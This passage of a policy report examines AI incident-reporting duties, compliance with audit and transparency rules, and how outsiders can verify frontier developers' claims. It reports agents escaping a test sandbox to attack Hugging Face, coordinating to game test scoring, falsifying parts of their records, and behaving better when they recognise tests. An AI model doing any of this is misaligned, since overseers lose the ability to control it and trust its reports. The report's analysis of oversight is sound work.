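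A more serious problem is that regulators could receive too many reports. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs. If a company carries out a billion runs in a year and an agent exceeds its permissions in one run in a million, a duty to report every case would produce 1,000 reports a year, or about three a day, which a regulator could read. At one in 10,000, there would be 100,000 reports, and the important ones would be easy to miss. Whether near-miss reporting is practical therefore depends a good deal on how a near miss is defined. "An agent gained access to a computer outside its test environment without the owner's permission" would produce far fewer reports than "an agent did something unintended", and it would have covered the Medicare breach.

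Liability may be the strongest objection to reporting duties, because the developer often has to discover an incident before anyone can report it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If every discovery brought a fine or a lawsuit, companies would have a reason to search less, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would never begin for a company that did not look.

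Governments have several ways to reduce the fear of reporting. China's measures allow lighter treatment for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported as required. An Indian committee on AI in finance recommended a tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure, and Australia's 2024 cybersecurity law limits how officials may use what companies tell the national coordinator. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, since 1976. A prompt report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation.

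The case for covering near misses is that they are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults earlier. Finding faults early matters especially for general-purpose models because a fault in one model can affect many users. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and does little damage may have the same weakness as one that later breaks into a hospital, but a rule that covers only deaths or billion-dollar losses would not require anyone to report the first break-in.

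A narrow trigger also requires a company to judge the severity of its own incident when it knows least about it. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but a near miss reaches the AI Office mainly if the provider decides that it has materially undermined the provider's case for the model's safety. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", because the developer both sees the problem and decides whether anyone else learns of it. The South Korean guidelines for finance avoid that judgement by treating a concern that an incident may occur as enough reason to report, but they are voluntary.

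These arguments support separate duties for serious incidents and near misses. Serious incidents justify a short deadline and a fine. For near misses, a government could ask for a monthly list in a standard form such as the OECD's, and penalize companies only for omissions and false entries, not for the near misses they report. It would also need to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and review them regularly, since otherwise a company could submit a short list because it had not looked for near misses.

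Someone would then have to read the lists together. Ten intrusions by agents built on the same model, each too small to count as serious, could point to a fault that can't be seen in any single report. Financial regulators in Europe already require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. But Schwab and colleagues found no AI rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions that requires this, and no body whose job is to compare reports from different developers.

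## Whether written requirements are carried out

Most of the duties described so far are too new for anyone to have measured compliance. California's and South Korea's laws took effect in January 2026, and Europe's rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The evidence comes from older and narrower schemes: the national programmes that governments report to the OECD, a New York City law on hiring software, a British register of algorithms, and the American system for clearing medical devices. None of these concerns frontier models, but in each case outsiders compared the written requirements with what people did.

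### Programmes that governments said they had evaluated

The OECD asks governments whether anyone has evaluated the initiatives they report. Susan Aaronson, the policy researcher who tabulated the older database, checked the answers as they stood in August 2022. After removing four duplicates and about 30 blanks from 814 entries, she had 780 initiatives from 61 countries and the EU. Governments claimed evaluations for 48 of them, and she went looking for each one:

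| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation with a stated method | 4 |
| A document labelled as an evaluation but with no method, which she counted as in progress | 3 |
| A report that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

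Aaronson defines an evaluation as an examination of whether a programme has met its objectives, while a report only describes the programme. In a report on its AI strategy, Japan said it had met some of its goals but gave little idea of how officials had reached that conclusion. The four actual evaluations also provide little information about AI. One covered Canada's national AI strategy, and the others covered a Canadian genomics programme, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority. Aaronson judged all four useful and credible but none completely independent.

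A missing document does not prove that nobody did the work. Norway's link did not lead to its evaluation either, and Aaronson got a copy only by emailing the source. But even if a proper evaluation existed behind every absent or broken link, the untranslated document was one too, and the three in progress were all finished, the total would still be only 40 of 780, or about one in twenty. It could be higher only if governments had evaluations that they didn't mention to the OECD.

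OECD officials replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. This is a fair defence of a two-year-old strategy, but a weaker one of the oldest entries, which include an Italian initiative from 1969 and a Belgian one from 1984. The OECD later reviewed the initiatives reported by May 2023, including national strategies' monitoring and evaluation frameworks. These frameworks set out how governments intend to judge their strategies, but Aaronson's results suggest that governments often don't do so, or at least don't publish their evaluations.

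### New York's audits of hiring software

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than any national duty to audit AI. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies may use an automated employment decision tool only if they give the required notices and ensure that an independent auditor audits the tool for bias every year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website.

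The main measure is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure.

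The ratio can also miss a good deal of bias because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that seem to satisfy the four-fifths rule could break it once these applicants are counted. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 30 applicants of unknown sex. If all 30 were women, the women's rate would be 42 / 130, or 0.32, and the ratio would fall to 0.65.

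For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants could have a perfect ratio of 1.0 on this measure even if all 50 were men.

### Who has complied?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits as a job applicant would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

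The students found no audit for 95 per cent of the employers, but that doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers, or might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. It might have put the report somewhere the students did not find. Or it might be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided to keep a bad result to itself. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which an outsider can count the employers that have complied but can't tell how many were required to.

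The difficulty comes mainly from the law's scope. The city's rules cover software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, meaning the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used the same software in a two-part decision, the law would apply to one that gave the score 51 per cent of the weight but not to one that gave it 49. Applicants do not see these weights. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

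Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. This effect of the law would not show up in a count of published audits.

Later searches found more audits but didn't solve this problem. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often but not always includes the kind of automation the law covers. The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who hadn't saved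 the earlier results could no longer see them there.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

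The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both teams had the same documents and law, so much of the difference must come from how carefully they looked. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

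The choice of companies matters even more than the missed problems. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the city's review could not have found an employer that used a tool and published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources meant it mainly acted on complaints. But under this law there would be little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own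 initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

### The British register

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government first published it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only "a relative handful" of records by that January, according to THINK Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025).

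Publication then sped up. Public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous year, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog. They had published the other six in the first two and a half years, and publication was voluntary for nearly all of that time. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

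The government also set itself a checkable target. Departments were to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every covered tool they had identified by March 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did.

The standard is government policy rather than law, and there is no fine for ignoring it. The government enforces it through spending approvals, as the minister Ian Murray explained in a written answer of February 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A team that asks for money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. Officials don't need to discover a breach, because the team has to come to them for approval. This check doesn't cover tools that need no new money, and it is easier for a team to commit to publishing a record than to produce one.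 The central team's deadline and its support for departments probably account for much of the remaining compliance.

The register has a scope problem similar to New York's. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the official guidance, the duty covers tools that interact directly with the public or have "a significant influence" on a decision with public effect, and departments judge what is significant. Murray also said that the government has no single mandatory system for counting the AI tools in use. The 125 records are good evidence that departments complied for the tools they identified, but outsiders cannot tell how many they overlooked. The 2025 target also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies that run many frontline services.

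A state audit noted that New York City likewise depends on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could mean that agencies are reporting better or that they are using more AI.

In Australia, outsiders can check agencies' disclosures item by item. Federal agencies publish statements on their use of AI, and a standard lists eight elements that each statement must contain, such as the date of the last update and a contact for the public. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* uses a language model to read successive versions of one agency's statement, and it found all eight elements. The check is easy because the agency, the location of its statement and the required contents are all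 known in advance. It shows that the agency describes its monitoring of AI, but not whether the monitoring works.

### Medical devices and their public summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them and publishes a summary of the evidence for each. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 summaries of devices that use AI, covering 2021 to 2025. They looked for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, a set of guidelines for trustworthy AI in healthcare. Software searched for keywords, and seven reviewers then judged whether each mention was meaningful. For example, they counted a test with clinicians but not a passing reference to usability standards.

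The researchers excluded 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence, and calculated their percentages from the remaining 519. This choice makes the published figures look better than the whole collection does. The last column below uses all 1,105 summaries and treats the excluded ones as having no evidence:

| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
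| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality (works across sites and populations) | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| None of the six | 128 | 24.7% | 64.6% |

No summary had evidence on all six principles. The share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 per cent. The chance that a summary covered at least three principles did not change significantly over the period.

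These numbers cover only what the public can read. Manufacturers also send the FDA confidential material, and Salih and colleagues warn that missing evidence in a summary does not prove non-compliance. FUTURE-AI comes from an international group of researchers, not a regulator, so a company that left explainability out of its summary usually broke no rule. The lead author of the FUTURE-AI guidelines is also an author of this study. The study is better evidence of a gap between what experts expect and what regulators make companies publish than of companies ignoring their duties.

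Robustness probably leads the table because reviewers have long expected data on whether a device performs consistently. Explainability has no settled test, so manufacturers and reviewers don't quite know what the file should contain. Much simpler information is also missing. An older review cited by Salih and colleagues found that the race or ethnicity of patients in the validation data was reported for only 3.6 per cent of 692 devices, and age was not reported for 81.6 per cent. Without these facts, doctors cannot tell whether a device was tested on patients like their own.

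### Why duties go unfulfilled

When an organisation decides for itself whether a duty applies to it, outsiders can't tell a lawful exemption from a breach. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations depends on a fact about the model, whereas the New York test depends on how an employer describes its own decisions. Rewording that description can change whether the law applies, even if the software stays the same. The European rule for high-risk systems also lets a provider conclude that it is exempt, but the provider must record its reasons and register the system, which gives inspectors records to start from.

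Someone must also be assigned to check compliance. The Cornell students made at most 620 half-hour searches, or about 310 hours of work, which is less than two months for one full-time employee. They covered twelve times as many employers as the city did in two years. A city official could then have used legal authority, which the students lacked, to ask each employer that had disclosed nothing whether it used a tool. Regulators have limited resources, but a first search of this kind is not expensive.

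Without published evidence, outsiders must rely on organizations to disclose failures they have reason to hide. Canadian departments must publish the answers behind their impact scores, so critics can at least dispute them. By contrast, the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI chose to write to it, 83 days later.

A penalty helps only if it is larger than the cost of complying, and New York's fines are too low for employers with poor impact ratios. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing a poor impact ratio may attract a federal discrimination case or a private lawsuit, which can cost much more. Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386 in the published audits. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line,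 and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

This is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, although the researchers can't prove it. Higher fines would change the comparison only if employers expected the city to catch them. Preventing published audits from being used against the employers who published them might do more, but it would also take evidence away from victims of discrimination.

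Compliance was best where organisations had to meet a requirement before getting something they wanted. British teams needed money, and device makers needed clearance. In both cases, someone was already reviewing their case and could refuse to continue. New York employers could start using a tool without asking anyone, and enforcement depended on complaints from applicants who probably didn't know the tool existed.

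A government that doesn't want to approve every use in advance could ask for a nil return, a signed statement that the duty does not apply and why. Tax authorities use these to distinguish people who owe nothing from people who haven't filed. In New York, each large employer would have to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. This would create some pointless paperwork for companies that do all their hiring by hand, which is a good reason to exempt small firms. But posting neither document would then be a breach, and a former recruiter or the software's vendor could contradict a false statement.

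## What the gap means for verifying advanced AI systems

In New York, outsiders could not tell which employers used the software that the hiring law covers. Frontier AI has less of this problem, because few companies can train a model with 10^26 operations and their names are well known. It is much harder to find out whether what these companies say about their models is true. A developer might make three claims:

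- the model lacks a dangerous capability
- its safeguards work
- the company reports serious incidents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much of this anyone can check under present rules. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped from an isolated environment with almost no internet connection and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack without help, and OpenAI learned only days later that its own test was the source.

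### The model lacks a dangerous capability

The hardest claim to establish is that a model cannot do something, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 attempts at breaking into a practice network and all of them fail. At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The result also applies only to the version the developer tested, with the tools the model had at the time.

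An outsider therefore needs the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the full records of what the model did. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act and its code of practice, the AI Office receives a little of this evidence and can evaluate the model directly. Everyone else gets at most a summary. In California, a reader can compare the developer's summary with its published framework but cannot repeat the tests behind the summary.

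The United States government also tests models, though no statute requires it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, examine their models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Euronews' *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (2026). In August, the White House went through an evaluation framework with the leading developers and then declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders do not know which companies the framework covers, what the criteria are or who applies them, so independent scholars cannot check the results.

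The framework may have real force, since the advocacy group ARI says the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The federal government therefore seems to be enforcing a requirement without a written duty, unlike most countries, which have written duties that nobody enforces. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify hiding who must submit a model or what counts as failing.

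### The safeguards work

Once a model is on sale, this claim is the easiest of the three to check. Anyone with an account can send it forbidden requests and count the refusals, without asking the developer for anything. The result goes out of date quickly, because a company can change its filters overnight.

California's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks adds another check, and at least one group has used it. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office would not confirm an investigation. Because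 companies write these frameworks themselves, they are also responsible for any ambiguity, and an outsider who spots a breach may end up arguing about what the company meant.

None of this helps with a model that its developer uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had turned the filters off for a legitimate reason, which left the isolated environment as the main safeguard. OpenAI had no duty to let outsiders inspect that environment beforehand. It has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether these measures work either.

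### Serious incidents are reported

Checking this claim requires comparing the incidents a company reports with those in its own records. Companies have no public duty to share those records with outsiders, and many incidents do not trigger a report. At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, a Californian official said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the law excludes events that occur during a safety evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

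Europe's reporting duty is broader but depends on how companies interpret it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about the duty's scope, which depends on one definition.

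A company that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. In July, KQED warned against treating silence from Meta and other developers as evidence that they had had no incidents. Within weeks, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### What outside access revealed

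Almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from somewhere other than a duty to report AI incidents:

| Who provided the information | How they got it | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Someone had broken into its systems and reached five customer datasets |
| OpenAI | An internal investigation | Its own models were responsible |
| METR and Redwood Research | An invitation from OpenAI | About 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack |
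| California's attorney general | An investigation that included a subpoena | OpenAI had counted more than 80 cases of lost control in testing and made 27 public |

Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Early accounts of the attack held that the models had been looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. A company that believed the early accounts might have secured its answer keys and left the faulty tasks in place.

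METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records it examined. The falsifications it found were minor and easy to spot, but any audit of an AI agent relies on such records. An auditor may therefore have to confirm that those records are accurate before using them to check anything else.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about harm to rights that a community shares. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July (statement quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues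 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The alleged gap between 80 incidents and the 27 published is hard to interpret. If most of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, 27 may have been a reasonable number to publish. No law defines a loss of control in testing, so there is no agreed figure to compare with the company's. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

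### Short visits and too much to read

METR's access was unusually good but still left large gaps. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven questions the two sides agreed on excluded the extent of the security failure, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

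The researchers' first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. By then they had about 285 records of agents' work. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 records, expanding and revising their report considerably after each return. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the published report would have been based on less than a quarter of those records, and readers could not have known what was missing.

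Better law could fix some of this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asks for legislation to compel access after sufficiently severe incidents, similar to the access of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The board's investigators do not need an airline's invitation, but METR needs one from the developer. The METR researchers acknowledge in their report that they knew a harsh account might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, but a statutory investigator would not face that trade-off.

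A right of access would not solve the problem of volume. Many of the records ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore relied on AI agents to analyse the records, but the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

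An experiment in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows how a reviewer can miss such errors. Yoo had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using evidence from the internal workings of another model. In one version, Yoo secretly swapped in evidence that belonged to a different passage. Reviewers judged 39 of the 60 reports to be largely right about the policy but badly wrong in their use of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A stronger model would probably do better, but a reader who checked only the conclusions would have approved most of these reports.

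Access also varies between companies and between visits. METR could not question the model most involved in the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Finding the root cause, such as the training that reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months and would need much deeper access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until evaluators get similar access everywhere, a company may have more published failures simply because it let more people examine its models.

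### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of test tasks as tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate of 5 per cent.

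Researchers already face this difficulty. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed one of its own July incidents, in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or behaved better because they suspected a test, or both. Recognising a test does not always lead to good conduct. The agents at OpenAI knew they were being tested, thought hard about how the test would be scored, and attacked a real company as a result.

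Lawmakers cannot make a test realistic through the wording of a statute, but they can rely less on tests by requiring developers to monitor models in real use and keep the records. Monitoring has limits too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a law names one monitoring technique, developers could easily comply with it long after the technique has stopped working. A safer law would require developers to show regularly that their monitoring still catches problems planted on purpose.

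### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a number that might avoid some of these troubles. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

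Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If it gives half of them 1/2 and the other half 1/8, its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*.

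OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The models' loss on this code was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would adopt common limits and would not cross the first until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

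This measure has advantages as a requirement. A computer can calculate it without anyone judging an answer, and developers already track it. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of training operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally favourable commentary, quotes a METR staff member who prefers the measure to computation for that reason.

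Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published his own company's figures, but he doubts that the measure would work as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he first objects that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because developers calculate it after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and before *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. A limit based on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same, since both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index.

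Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Their scores are also not comparable, because each company tests on its own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive and so easier to predict, the same model might score 0.70 there and 0.80 at a rival. A limit of 0.75 would stop one company and let the other continue. An independent body could hold a common secret text, but it would have to run every developer's raw model on that text or supervise the developer doing so. Outsiders now lack that kind of access.

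Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much progress would continue. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that this is far from certain, because companies that could not improve pretraining might work much harder on everything else.

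Perplexity therefore supplies a measure and a method, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold, the milestone for monitoring, who would check, or what would happen after a breach. Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign. A sharp fall in loss would give evaluators a reason to examine a model more closely before its final training, and a false alarm would do little harm.

### Proposals for checking developers

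In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit outside *embedded evaluators* with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control, and pacing the frontier. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

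Embedded evaluators would fill the largest gaps in current duties, because they could see internal models, test environments and incident records. They could also check whether a company kept to a waiting period. Someone would still have to define "much stronger", and the dispute over perplexity shows how difficult that is.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own rules, often to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit. Audits are hardest on newcomers, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Developers' proposals can also be vague where that suits them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) of an OpenAI plan found that it specified how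 federal law would preempt state law far more fully than it specified measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess companies.

But the charge does not justify leaving things as they are. Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's power, and he concludes that the industry should not police itself. Smaller laboratories already fear that, under the private federal framework, Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Capture is easier when the criteria are secret. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by exempting smaller developers, publishing the criteria and having people without a stake in the companies write them.

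The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It includes outside reviews but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". An outsider might learn that a company had commissioned an audit, but could not require one or see the findings.

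In Europe, the binding duty already exists, and the debate is about enforcing it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations object that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell support the letter. The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things such as computation and evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Computation is easier to verify, because a large training run leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts. Checking evaluation results requires access to the model and staff who can repeat the tests.

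Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These are the right subjects, but so far they are only broad topics. Governments have been agreeing on broad topics since 2019, and a compact would add something only if it stated who may inspect a developer and what they may see.

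Mandatory audits are the most demanding proposal. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* describes a minimum regime with four elements: a defined safety standard, an independent audit against it before release, a regulator that can block a model that fails, and incident reporting after release. The last three require money and political will, but defining the standard requires knowledge that nobody fully has yet. The EU, for example, delayed its rules for high-risk AI because the standards they depend on weren't ready. A government could begin by auditing facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and reported every incident in its logs, and add judgements about safety as the science improves.

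### Should the rules be fixed or flexible?

Some people see the lack of precise tests as a strength. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets out principles rather than particular laws, with a "trust but verify" approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill partly because he thought rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His office now tells critics of SB 53 that the law was designed to be updated.

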